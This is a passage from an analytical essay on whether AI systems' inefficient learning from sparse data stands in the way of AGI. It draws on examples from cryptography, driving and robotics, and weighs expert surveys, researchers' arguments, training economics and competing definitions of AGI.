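For P-256, one of the best-known curves, the starting number was 871,696,354, which corresponds to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years before it was found, checked it with his own program. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes how the program starts the generator at a given second, cuts the output into 20-byte pieces and tests whether each piece gives a valid curve. The 1,842nd piece from the P-256 starting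 time is the published seed. Six starting times account for all ten published seeds for this family of curves.

The match cannot be a coincidence. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and each of the ten seeds is within the first 7,026 pieces after its starting time. That gives about 440 billion possible seeds, out of 2¹⁶⁰ strings of 20 bytes. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among the 440 billion is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁶. So 20 bytes, though very little data, were enough to confirm the right explanation once someone had thought of it.

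The same figures make a backdoor implausible. A known idea for hiding one needed a choice of about 2⁷⁰ seeds, or 70 bits of freedom. Valsorda calculates that choosing any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves would have given barely 30 bits.

It is still unclear why the procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published. None of the explanations Valsorda considered fits well. The original program might have had a bug that rejected good curves half the time, or it might have used some of the random numbers for another purpose.

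This is a good example of sound reasoning from sparse evidence, and it succeeded where people with the same clues had not. But Claude did not have to learn a new kind of rule. The generator and the methods for breaking others like it are decades old, so pretraining had probably supplied both the right explanation and a way to test it. The answer was also easy to check, and few real mysteries come with a test that can confirm a guess to within 1 in 10³⁶. We also can't tell from one published success how often models fail at similar problems.

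### Driving and robots

Driving offers plenty of data but no easy way to check whether a car will handle every situation. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the 16 years of experience the teenager brings to that practice, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

At 16 waking hours a day, those years come to about 93,000 hours, or some 4,700 times the driving practice. Counting them therefore reduces the gap from a factor of millions to a factor of thousands. By Patel's ratio, the companies' data would then amount to 93 million to 930 million hours, or about 3 to 28 billion miles at 30 miles an hour.

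A driverless fleet may drive much farther than its network needs to learn. Most miles are uneventful, and companies collect them partly to find rare dangers and to test the car. In the United States, road accidents kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death, because a car as deadly as human drivers would have only an e⁻³, or about 5%, chance of driving that far without one. Teenagers don't have to provide such proof before they drive. The network also has to fit on the car's computer, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance.

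These points weaken the comparison, but they do not refute Byrnes's objection that no known learning program could use years of general experience to master driving quickly.

Robotics provides some of the best current evidence for premise 2, that networks alone cannot learn and reason robustly from sparse, ambiguous data. According to Patel, a person can learn to operate almost any humanoid robot or robot arm by remote control within hours. If the machine can do useful work when a person controls it, its motors and joints are not the main obstacle. Yet in June 2026, millions of hours of recorded demonstrations were still not enough for networks to do complex, open-ended tasks with such machines. The human operator has a lifetime of experience using hands, which no robot has had, but a network trained on that many demonstrations also has extensive experience to draw on.

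Physical tasks are much harder for networks to practice than mathematics. A failed grasp can break something, someone may have to put the objects back, and no program can check exactly whether a kitchen is tidy. The slow progress on physical tasks could therefore reflect a shortage of practice that is easy to repeat and score, as well as a weakness in how networks learn.

### Learning on the job

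Unlike a new employee, a language model usually doesn't get better with experience, because its developer stops changing the weights when training ends. One reason is that millions of people use the same weights, so what the model learns from one customer could change the answers that others get or reveal private information. Training on new material can also damage old skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. And if the weights kept changing, the developer's safety tests would soon be out of date.

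Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that users can teach a language model only by giving it written notes on earlier mistakes, and he has called this a major obstacle to replacing office workers. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, an essay replying to his argument, quotes his comparison with learning the saxophone. A student makes one attempt and has to leave at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play. Patel argues that no student will learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

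His own experience of writing with a model is more encouraging than the comparison. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, and he rewrote them. After about four corrections it started making good suggestions, so it had picked up something of his style from very few examples. But it lost what it had learned when the session ended. He suggests saving such corrections and putting them in the prompt next time. Likewise, a coding model may undo an earlier improvement because it no longer has the reason for it, and a comment in the code giving the reason may prevent this.

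Notes work best for knowledge that someone can put into words. GPT-6 Astra nearly mastered ARC Prize's games in 2026 by recording rules and plans, and Zhao and colleagues' chess system improved by rewriting its own textbook, both without changing their weights. Physical skill and taste are harder to write down. Models also do not always use very long prompts well.

The Princeton networks that learned from children's sound recordings depended on nightly repetition, which suggests that rehearsal helps a network keep what it has learned as its weights continue to change. However, these were small networks learning to recognise speech, and a deployed model would have to retain thousands of other skills.

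The essay also quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks the difference between models and people is one of degree. In his view, people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models can already learn this way in training, but they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment. Greenblatt saw both abilities improving. If he is right, further training could solve the problem, contrary to premise 3.

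### What a new skill costs

Until models can learn on the job, developers have to teach them skills in advance. Patel claims that teaching each skill takes hundreds of experts. As evidence, he cites job advertisements for people who will turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal reviews of company mergers. He also points out that the industry supplying such data earns billions of dollars a year.

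His other claim, that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task, follows from how reinforcement learning works. Take GRPO, the method he mentions. The model makes a group of attempts, and each receives a score r. The method then calculates

advantage = (r − average score) / standard deviation of the scores

and makes the steps in attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight attempts succeed and score 1 while the others score 0, each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will fail 16 times in a row in 85% of cases, so it needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of even one success.

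A mark of right or wrong also carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.08 bits when the chance of success is 1%, even if the attempt ran to thousands of words. A teacher who says "you forgot to carry the 1" tells a student far more. Much of the inefficiency may therefore come from the feedback, and richer feedback might reduce the number of attempts needed.

The evidence about experts is weaker, because hiring hundreds of people to teach a model a skill doesn't mean the model would fail with ten. A company may want near-perfect reliability across every kind of document, and it can spread the cost over many users. Finding out how much data a skill needs would require training the same model on examples from 10, 100 and 1,000 experts and comparing the results. Developers seldom disclose such results or their training data. This also limits what a success can show, because a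 task that looks new to a customer may be one that experts were paid to demonstrate.

### Longer tasks

Tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, give a broader measure than a list of successes because they also count failures. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

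A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most jobs. If a model were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, a time horizon of 27 hours at 50% reliability would shrink to about nine hours at 80% and 23 minutes at 99%. Real failures are probably less regular, but the calculation shows why a model with a long time horizon can still need supervision.

Even so, a task that takes a skilled person 27 hours usually involves learning how an unfamiliar problem works, and a model with fixed weights has to learn this from what it reads and records during the task. The rapid growth of the horizon is evidence against premise 3 for such tasks. But METR's clearest results come from tasks with checkable answers in a field with abundant data, so they provide little evidence about a robot in a kitchen or an assistant that has to learn one employer's preferences over several months.

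## Whether the weakness stands in the way of AGI

In the largest survey on whether existing methods will lead to AGI, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce it, The Decoder reports. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the survey in 2025 for a report on the future of the field. According to AAAI (2025), 475 people replied, of whom 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in company research.

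Respondents chose which topics to answer. Just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots. If the share for the AGI questions was in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them. A random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about seven points, but that margin doesn't apply here because respondents chose whether to answer.

The wording is a bigger problem. Reasoning models were only months old, so respondents may have disagreed about whether they were a "current approach". The question also did not mention sparse or ambiguous data. According to The Decoder, the report's panel named weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory for events, causal reasoning and dealing with the physical world, and a sceptical respondent could have had any of these in mind. On another question, which came closer to Marcus's position, about 62% thought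 that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. It is hard to say what "half" would mean for a network that writes and runs its own code.

A newer survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), asks AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) when AGI will arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert saw a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these figures gives very roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These forecasts are compatible with the AAAI result, because someone can expect AGI in 2050 and also expect it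 to need a new method.

### How well such forecasts have held up

Experts have repeatedly underestimated progress on tasks with checkable answers. Both experts and superforecasters had forecast too little progress on three older benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025), the median of 339 experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, in November 2026. One early success does not prove that 60% was too low, but few of the experts can have expected it within about a year.

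The 2026 survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert predicted that AI would reach a time horizon of 3.4 hours on METR's software tasks, at 80% reliability, by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected the time horizon to reach eight hours by 2030. METR's November results are very roughly equivalent to nine hours at 80% reliability, but they come from different tasks, so they don't settle whether AI has already reached that level.

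FutureSearch tracked a group of forecasters and found that everyone who changed their predicted date for AGI between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. In 2025, only one of them had moved theirs earlier.

A researcher's workplace also seems to influence the answer. Field interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Those at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while those at universities more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. Sceptics replied that companies answer to investors and have reason to exaggerate. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that talk of an intelligence explosion could make a person look like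 "a bit of a crackpot". Two-thirds of the AAAI sample came from universities, so a survey with more company researchers might have produced a different majority.

These surveys are good evidence that the AAAI respondents' doubts were common among academics in early 2025, but weak evidence about whether the doubts were right. The experts' misses do not show that they are also too pessimistic about robots or learning on the job, where progress has been slower and answers are harder to check.

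### The case for a core obstacle

In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, gives one of the most detailed arguments on this question. He thinks that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is fundamental. He describes a coding model that does very well on difficult tests but introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

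His explanation compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. A model resembles the first student, but with even more practice, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more. They may also choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want the model to do well on, in which case good results would be weak evidence of how well it does other work.

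Sutskever considers whether evolution could account for the difference. He accepts that it may have given people an excellent prior for seeing and moving, which their ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. But mathematics and programming are recent, and people learn those quickly and reliably too. He infers that people may have "better machine learning, period". This is a good argument against an inherited prior specific to mathematics, but people could still have inherited a general one, such as a tendency to look for objects, causes and simple rules, which would help with both old and new skills.

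Sutskever also suggests that part of the human advantage might be our value function, which in reinforcement learning estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that something went wrong, and learner drivers can sense that they are driving badly without an examiner. He recalls a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still talk and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose socks and made terrible financial decisions. Emotions may therefore supply part of a person's value function, and evolution may have built them in.

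Sutskever is still optimistic about neural networks. When Patel mentions that a value function may be hard to learn, he answers that there is nothing deep learning can't do. He expects someone to find a better way to train networks and regards people as proof that one exists, although he allows that neurons might do more computation than researchers think. But he rejects the idea that a hundred times more of the same would transform everything. His view supports premise 3, that more data, larger networks or further training cannot make up for the weakness, only if "further training" means training by today's methods.

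Other prominent critics also want a different kind of learning, but they disagree about which.

- Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not lead to human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reports. He thinks text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. He wants networks that learn a world model, meaning an ability to predict what will happen next and what their actions would change, largely from video. He has since left Meta to start a company that works on this.
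- Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn to imitate what people say instead of learning what happens when they act. Without a goal in the world, he argued, nothing in ordinary use tells them whether they did well. He wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions, as animals do.
- The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models with writing and libraries, which pass on what people have already found out. Children also find out new things by experiment. In one of her group's studies, participants had to choose an object for drawing a circle without a compass. A ruler goes with a compass but is useless here, while a teapot has a round base. Children chose the teapot more often than the language models of 2023 did.

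Tenenbaum proposes building a hybrid machine that starts like a baby, with some of the knowledge that children seem to start with. Sutton's proposal is nearly the opposite, and he has long argued that methods that learn for themselves overtake methods that rely on knowledge people build in. Because the proposals differ this much, agreement that something is missing is weaker support for any one account of what it is.

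Sutton's and Gopnik's arguments have weakened somewhat, because GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of ARC Prize's games by acting and watching the results, which is part of what they said language models could not do. But the model's weights did not change, and a game quickly shows whether a move worked. LeCun's argument has held up better, because networks still have trouble with open-ended physical tasks. The AAAI report says watching may not be enough for such tasks, because an agent that only watches video tends to learn which things occur together, while one that can act can test what causes what. The report adds that a body makes such tests possible but is not strictly necessary, and that researchers have found no intrinsic obstacle to building robots with human-level abilities.

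### Why an inefficient learner can still pay

Even if networks learn much less efficiently than people, companies may be able to afford the extra training because they can copy a trained network as often as they like, whereas training a person benefits only one worker.

Suppose it costs $50,000 to train a person for a job, and a network needs 1,000 times as much, or $50 million. Dividing that sum by the number of people whose work the network does gives the training cost per worker:

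| People whose work the network does | Training cost for each |
|---|---|
| 1 | $50 million |
| 200 | $250,000 |
| 1,000 | $50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $50 |

In general, if training a network costs k times as much as training a person, the network becomes cheaper once it does the work of more than k people. If a network cost 500,000 times as much to train but did the work of a million people, its training would cost $25,000 per worker, half the cost of training a person. These figures leave out a person's wages and the cost of running the network, which can be high.

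Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument even though he thinks networks learn very inefficiently. Training on common tasks is the easiest to pay for, since many customers share the cost. He thinks the growth in AI companies' revenue suggests that adding such tasks to the training data is enormously valuable.

By the same arithmetic, training a network is harder to justify for rare skills. If only 200 people do a certain job, training the network costs five times as much as training all of them, and it would never be worth spending $50 million to teach it a skill that matters only to one employee's manager. So the argument depends on how much work consists of common tasks.

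An invented example shows why this is difficult. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, and the second most common comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Many things, such as word frequencies, roughly follow this pattern. Training on the 1,000 most common kinds would then cover 52% of all work, 10,000 kinds would cover 68%, and 100,000 would cover 84%, so each additional 16 points would take ten times as many kinds. Even at 84%, a system that did 20 tasks a day would meet an unfamiliar kind on 97% of days.

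Training on one task usually helps with similar ones, so a real network should do better than this. It can also learn from explanations and examples in its prompt. If a model can learn the remaining tasks that way, nobody has to train it on them in advance, and the long list of rare tasks is no longer an obstacle. Astra's games are the best evidence that a model can learn some kinds of task this way. The evidence is much weaker for skills that take months to learn or are hard to describe in notes.

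Sutskever objects to picturing AGI as a system that can already do every job. He thinks the term "AGI" misleads people, because by that standard "a human being is not an AGI". A person has some basic skills but lacks a huge amount of knowledge, and keeps learning. Sutskever would rather build something like a brilliant 15-year-old and send it out to become a programmer or a doctor. That plan depends mainly on the system learning efficiently after deployment, and spreading the cost of earlier training is no substitute for that.

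### Could automated research find a better learner?

AI companies may have another way around the weakness. Patel describes their plan as first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers solve the problem of sample efficiency, which is how well a learner performs for a given amount of data. A system would not need to learn like a person to automate AI research, because that work is largely mathematics and programming, where models already have abundant data and can check many of their answers.

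People inside the leading AI companies take the idea seriously. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 of their employees, says that the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. The employees signed because they were worried about losing control of the process, and they asked the US government to support ways of slowing it. This makes the statement less likely to be mere advertising, but it is evidence of what the companies believe, not of what automated research would discover.

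Progress toward this goal is easy to measure, because a researcher, human or AI, can fix the amount of text, change the learning method and score the result. The BabyLM competition already does this, and an AI research system, Qiushi Engine, designed one of its leading models. But that system's last reported improvement was a small adjustment to a known method, and cutting the data needed by a factor of thousands would probably take a more original idea.

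Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed drew the same distinction between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought a model could easily generate ideas but would struggle to tell which were good. One PhD student pointed out that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while a network tends to learn what is typical.

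Testing ideas also takes computing power, which 11 of the interviewees named as a possible limit. Sutskever thinks computing power matters less for testing a new idea than for building the best product. The network that began the deep learning boom in 2012 ran on two graphics cards, and the experiments that introduced the transformer used no more than 64 2017-era cards. He thinks AI now has more companies than ideas. Patel replies that the transformer became standard only after people had tested it with more and more computing power. If Sutskever is right, a model that could recognise a promising idea would speed up the search a great deal, and more than a model that only wrote code faster.

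Even if the search produces a network that learns as efficiently as a person, the network would still need some experience of each skill, and some experience takes time to collect. A surgeon learns partly from how patients recover, and a manager from how a decision turns out a year later. Patel suggests to Sutskever that many copies of a network could do different jobs at once and combine what they learn. If this worked perfectly, 1,000 copies could gather 10,000 hours of practice in ten hours, but they would still have to wait five years to learn how patients are doing five years after surgery. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Automated research could therefore remove the need for huge amounts of data and still leave a delay in fields where results arrive slowly.

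### Data or algorithms?

How far automated research could help depends partly on what has driven progress so far. If progress came mainly from better algorithms, automated researchers might find more of them, and one improvement could help with every skill. If it came mainly from new data, they would have to keep producing data for each skill.

Patel thinks it was mainly data. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that models with publicly available weights were only four months behind the best private ones. A competitor can train on a private model's answers, but those answers do not reveal the details of its design or training. Patel reasons that if those details mattered most, catching up would be harder.

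The short lag has other possible explanations. Employees change companies, researchers publish methods, and several groups can have the same idea at about the same time. Routes of this kind came up in three of the interviews in Field and colleagues' study, in discussions of whether a company could keep an advance to itself. If a private model uses a new method to find good answers, competitors who don't have the method can also get some of the benefit by training a network on those answers.

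The line between data and algorithms is also blurred. Patel describes reinforcement learning as a way of producing data, but someone had to invent a procedure that does it well. Small-scale experiments show that methods can matter on their own. When Gupta and colleagues changed only the training procedure, networks that had been close to guessing learned to recognise sameness from the same pictures. Testing this in the largest models would require training a new design on old data and an old design on new data, then comparing both with the originals. Companies seldom publish such comparisons, so Patel's claim is plausible but unproven.

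### What counts as an obstacle under each definition

In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Whether a weakness with sparse data stands in the way of AGI depends heavily on how AGI is defined and tested.

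| Definition of AGI | What inefficient learning means for it |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize: acquiring any human skill as efficiently as a person | A system that learns less efficiently is not AGI, whatever else it can do |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matching a well-educated adult in ten abilities | The amount of earlier training does not matter, but the system must reason from a few instances and store new memories |
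| LEAP's 2026 survey: outperforming strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Training costs do not matter, but rare occupations count as much as common ones |
| OpenAI's Charter: outperforming people at most economically valuable work | It matters only if too much valuable work is unfamiliar, physical or specific to one workplace |

LEAP's definition is more precise than the others about money. The system has to beat 90% of the professionals in each occupation on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The definition sets no limit on the cost of training. But the system has to meet the standard in every occupation, so the long list of rare tasks matters again. A network that did most office work very well could meet the Charter's standard for that kind of work and still fail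 LEAP's because of a few hundred small professions.

People who call the weakness an obstacle may also mean that AGI is impossible without a new idea, that it would take longer, or that it would cost more.

The claim of impossibility is strongest under ARC Prize's definition if one counts everything a network learned in training. Patel's calculation from scaling laws suggests that size alone cannot close a gap of thousands of times or more, so networks would need another way of learning. If one counts only what happens after training, Astra's results in the games make the claim much harder to defend. Under the Charter's definition, the claim would require that training and prompts can never cover some large part of the economy, and no critic has identified such a part with certainty. Robotics is the most plausible candidate, but progress there could also be slow because data takes time to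 collect.

The claim that this weakness will delay AGI is easier to defend than the claim that it will prevent it. Sutskever says that a value function would make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything done with one can be done without it, "just more slowly". Progress in robotics, medicine and long-term management may also be slow but possible, because today's methods need many attempts and each attempt in these fields takes time.

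Cost can be an obstacle even where the method already works. Astra's best run on ARC Prize's games cost roughly 20 times as much per game as a human tester. Office work done at a similar ratio would exceed LEAP's limit of five times the cost of human labour, even if the work were perfect. The open model in Frieder's competition entry played such games on a single graphics card, which suggests that the cost ratio can fall without a new theory of learning.
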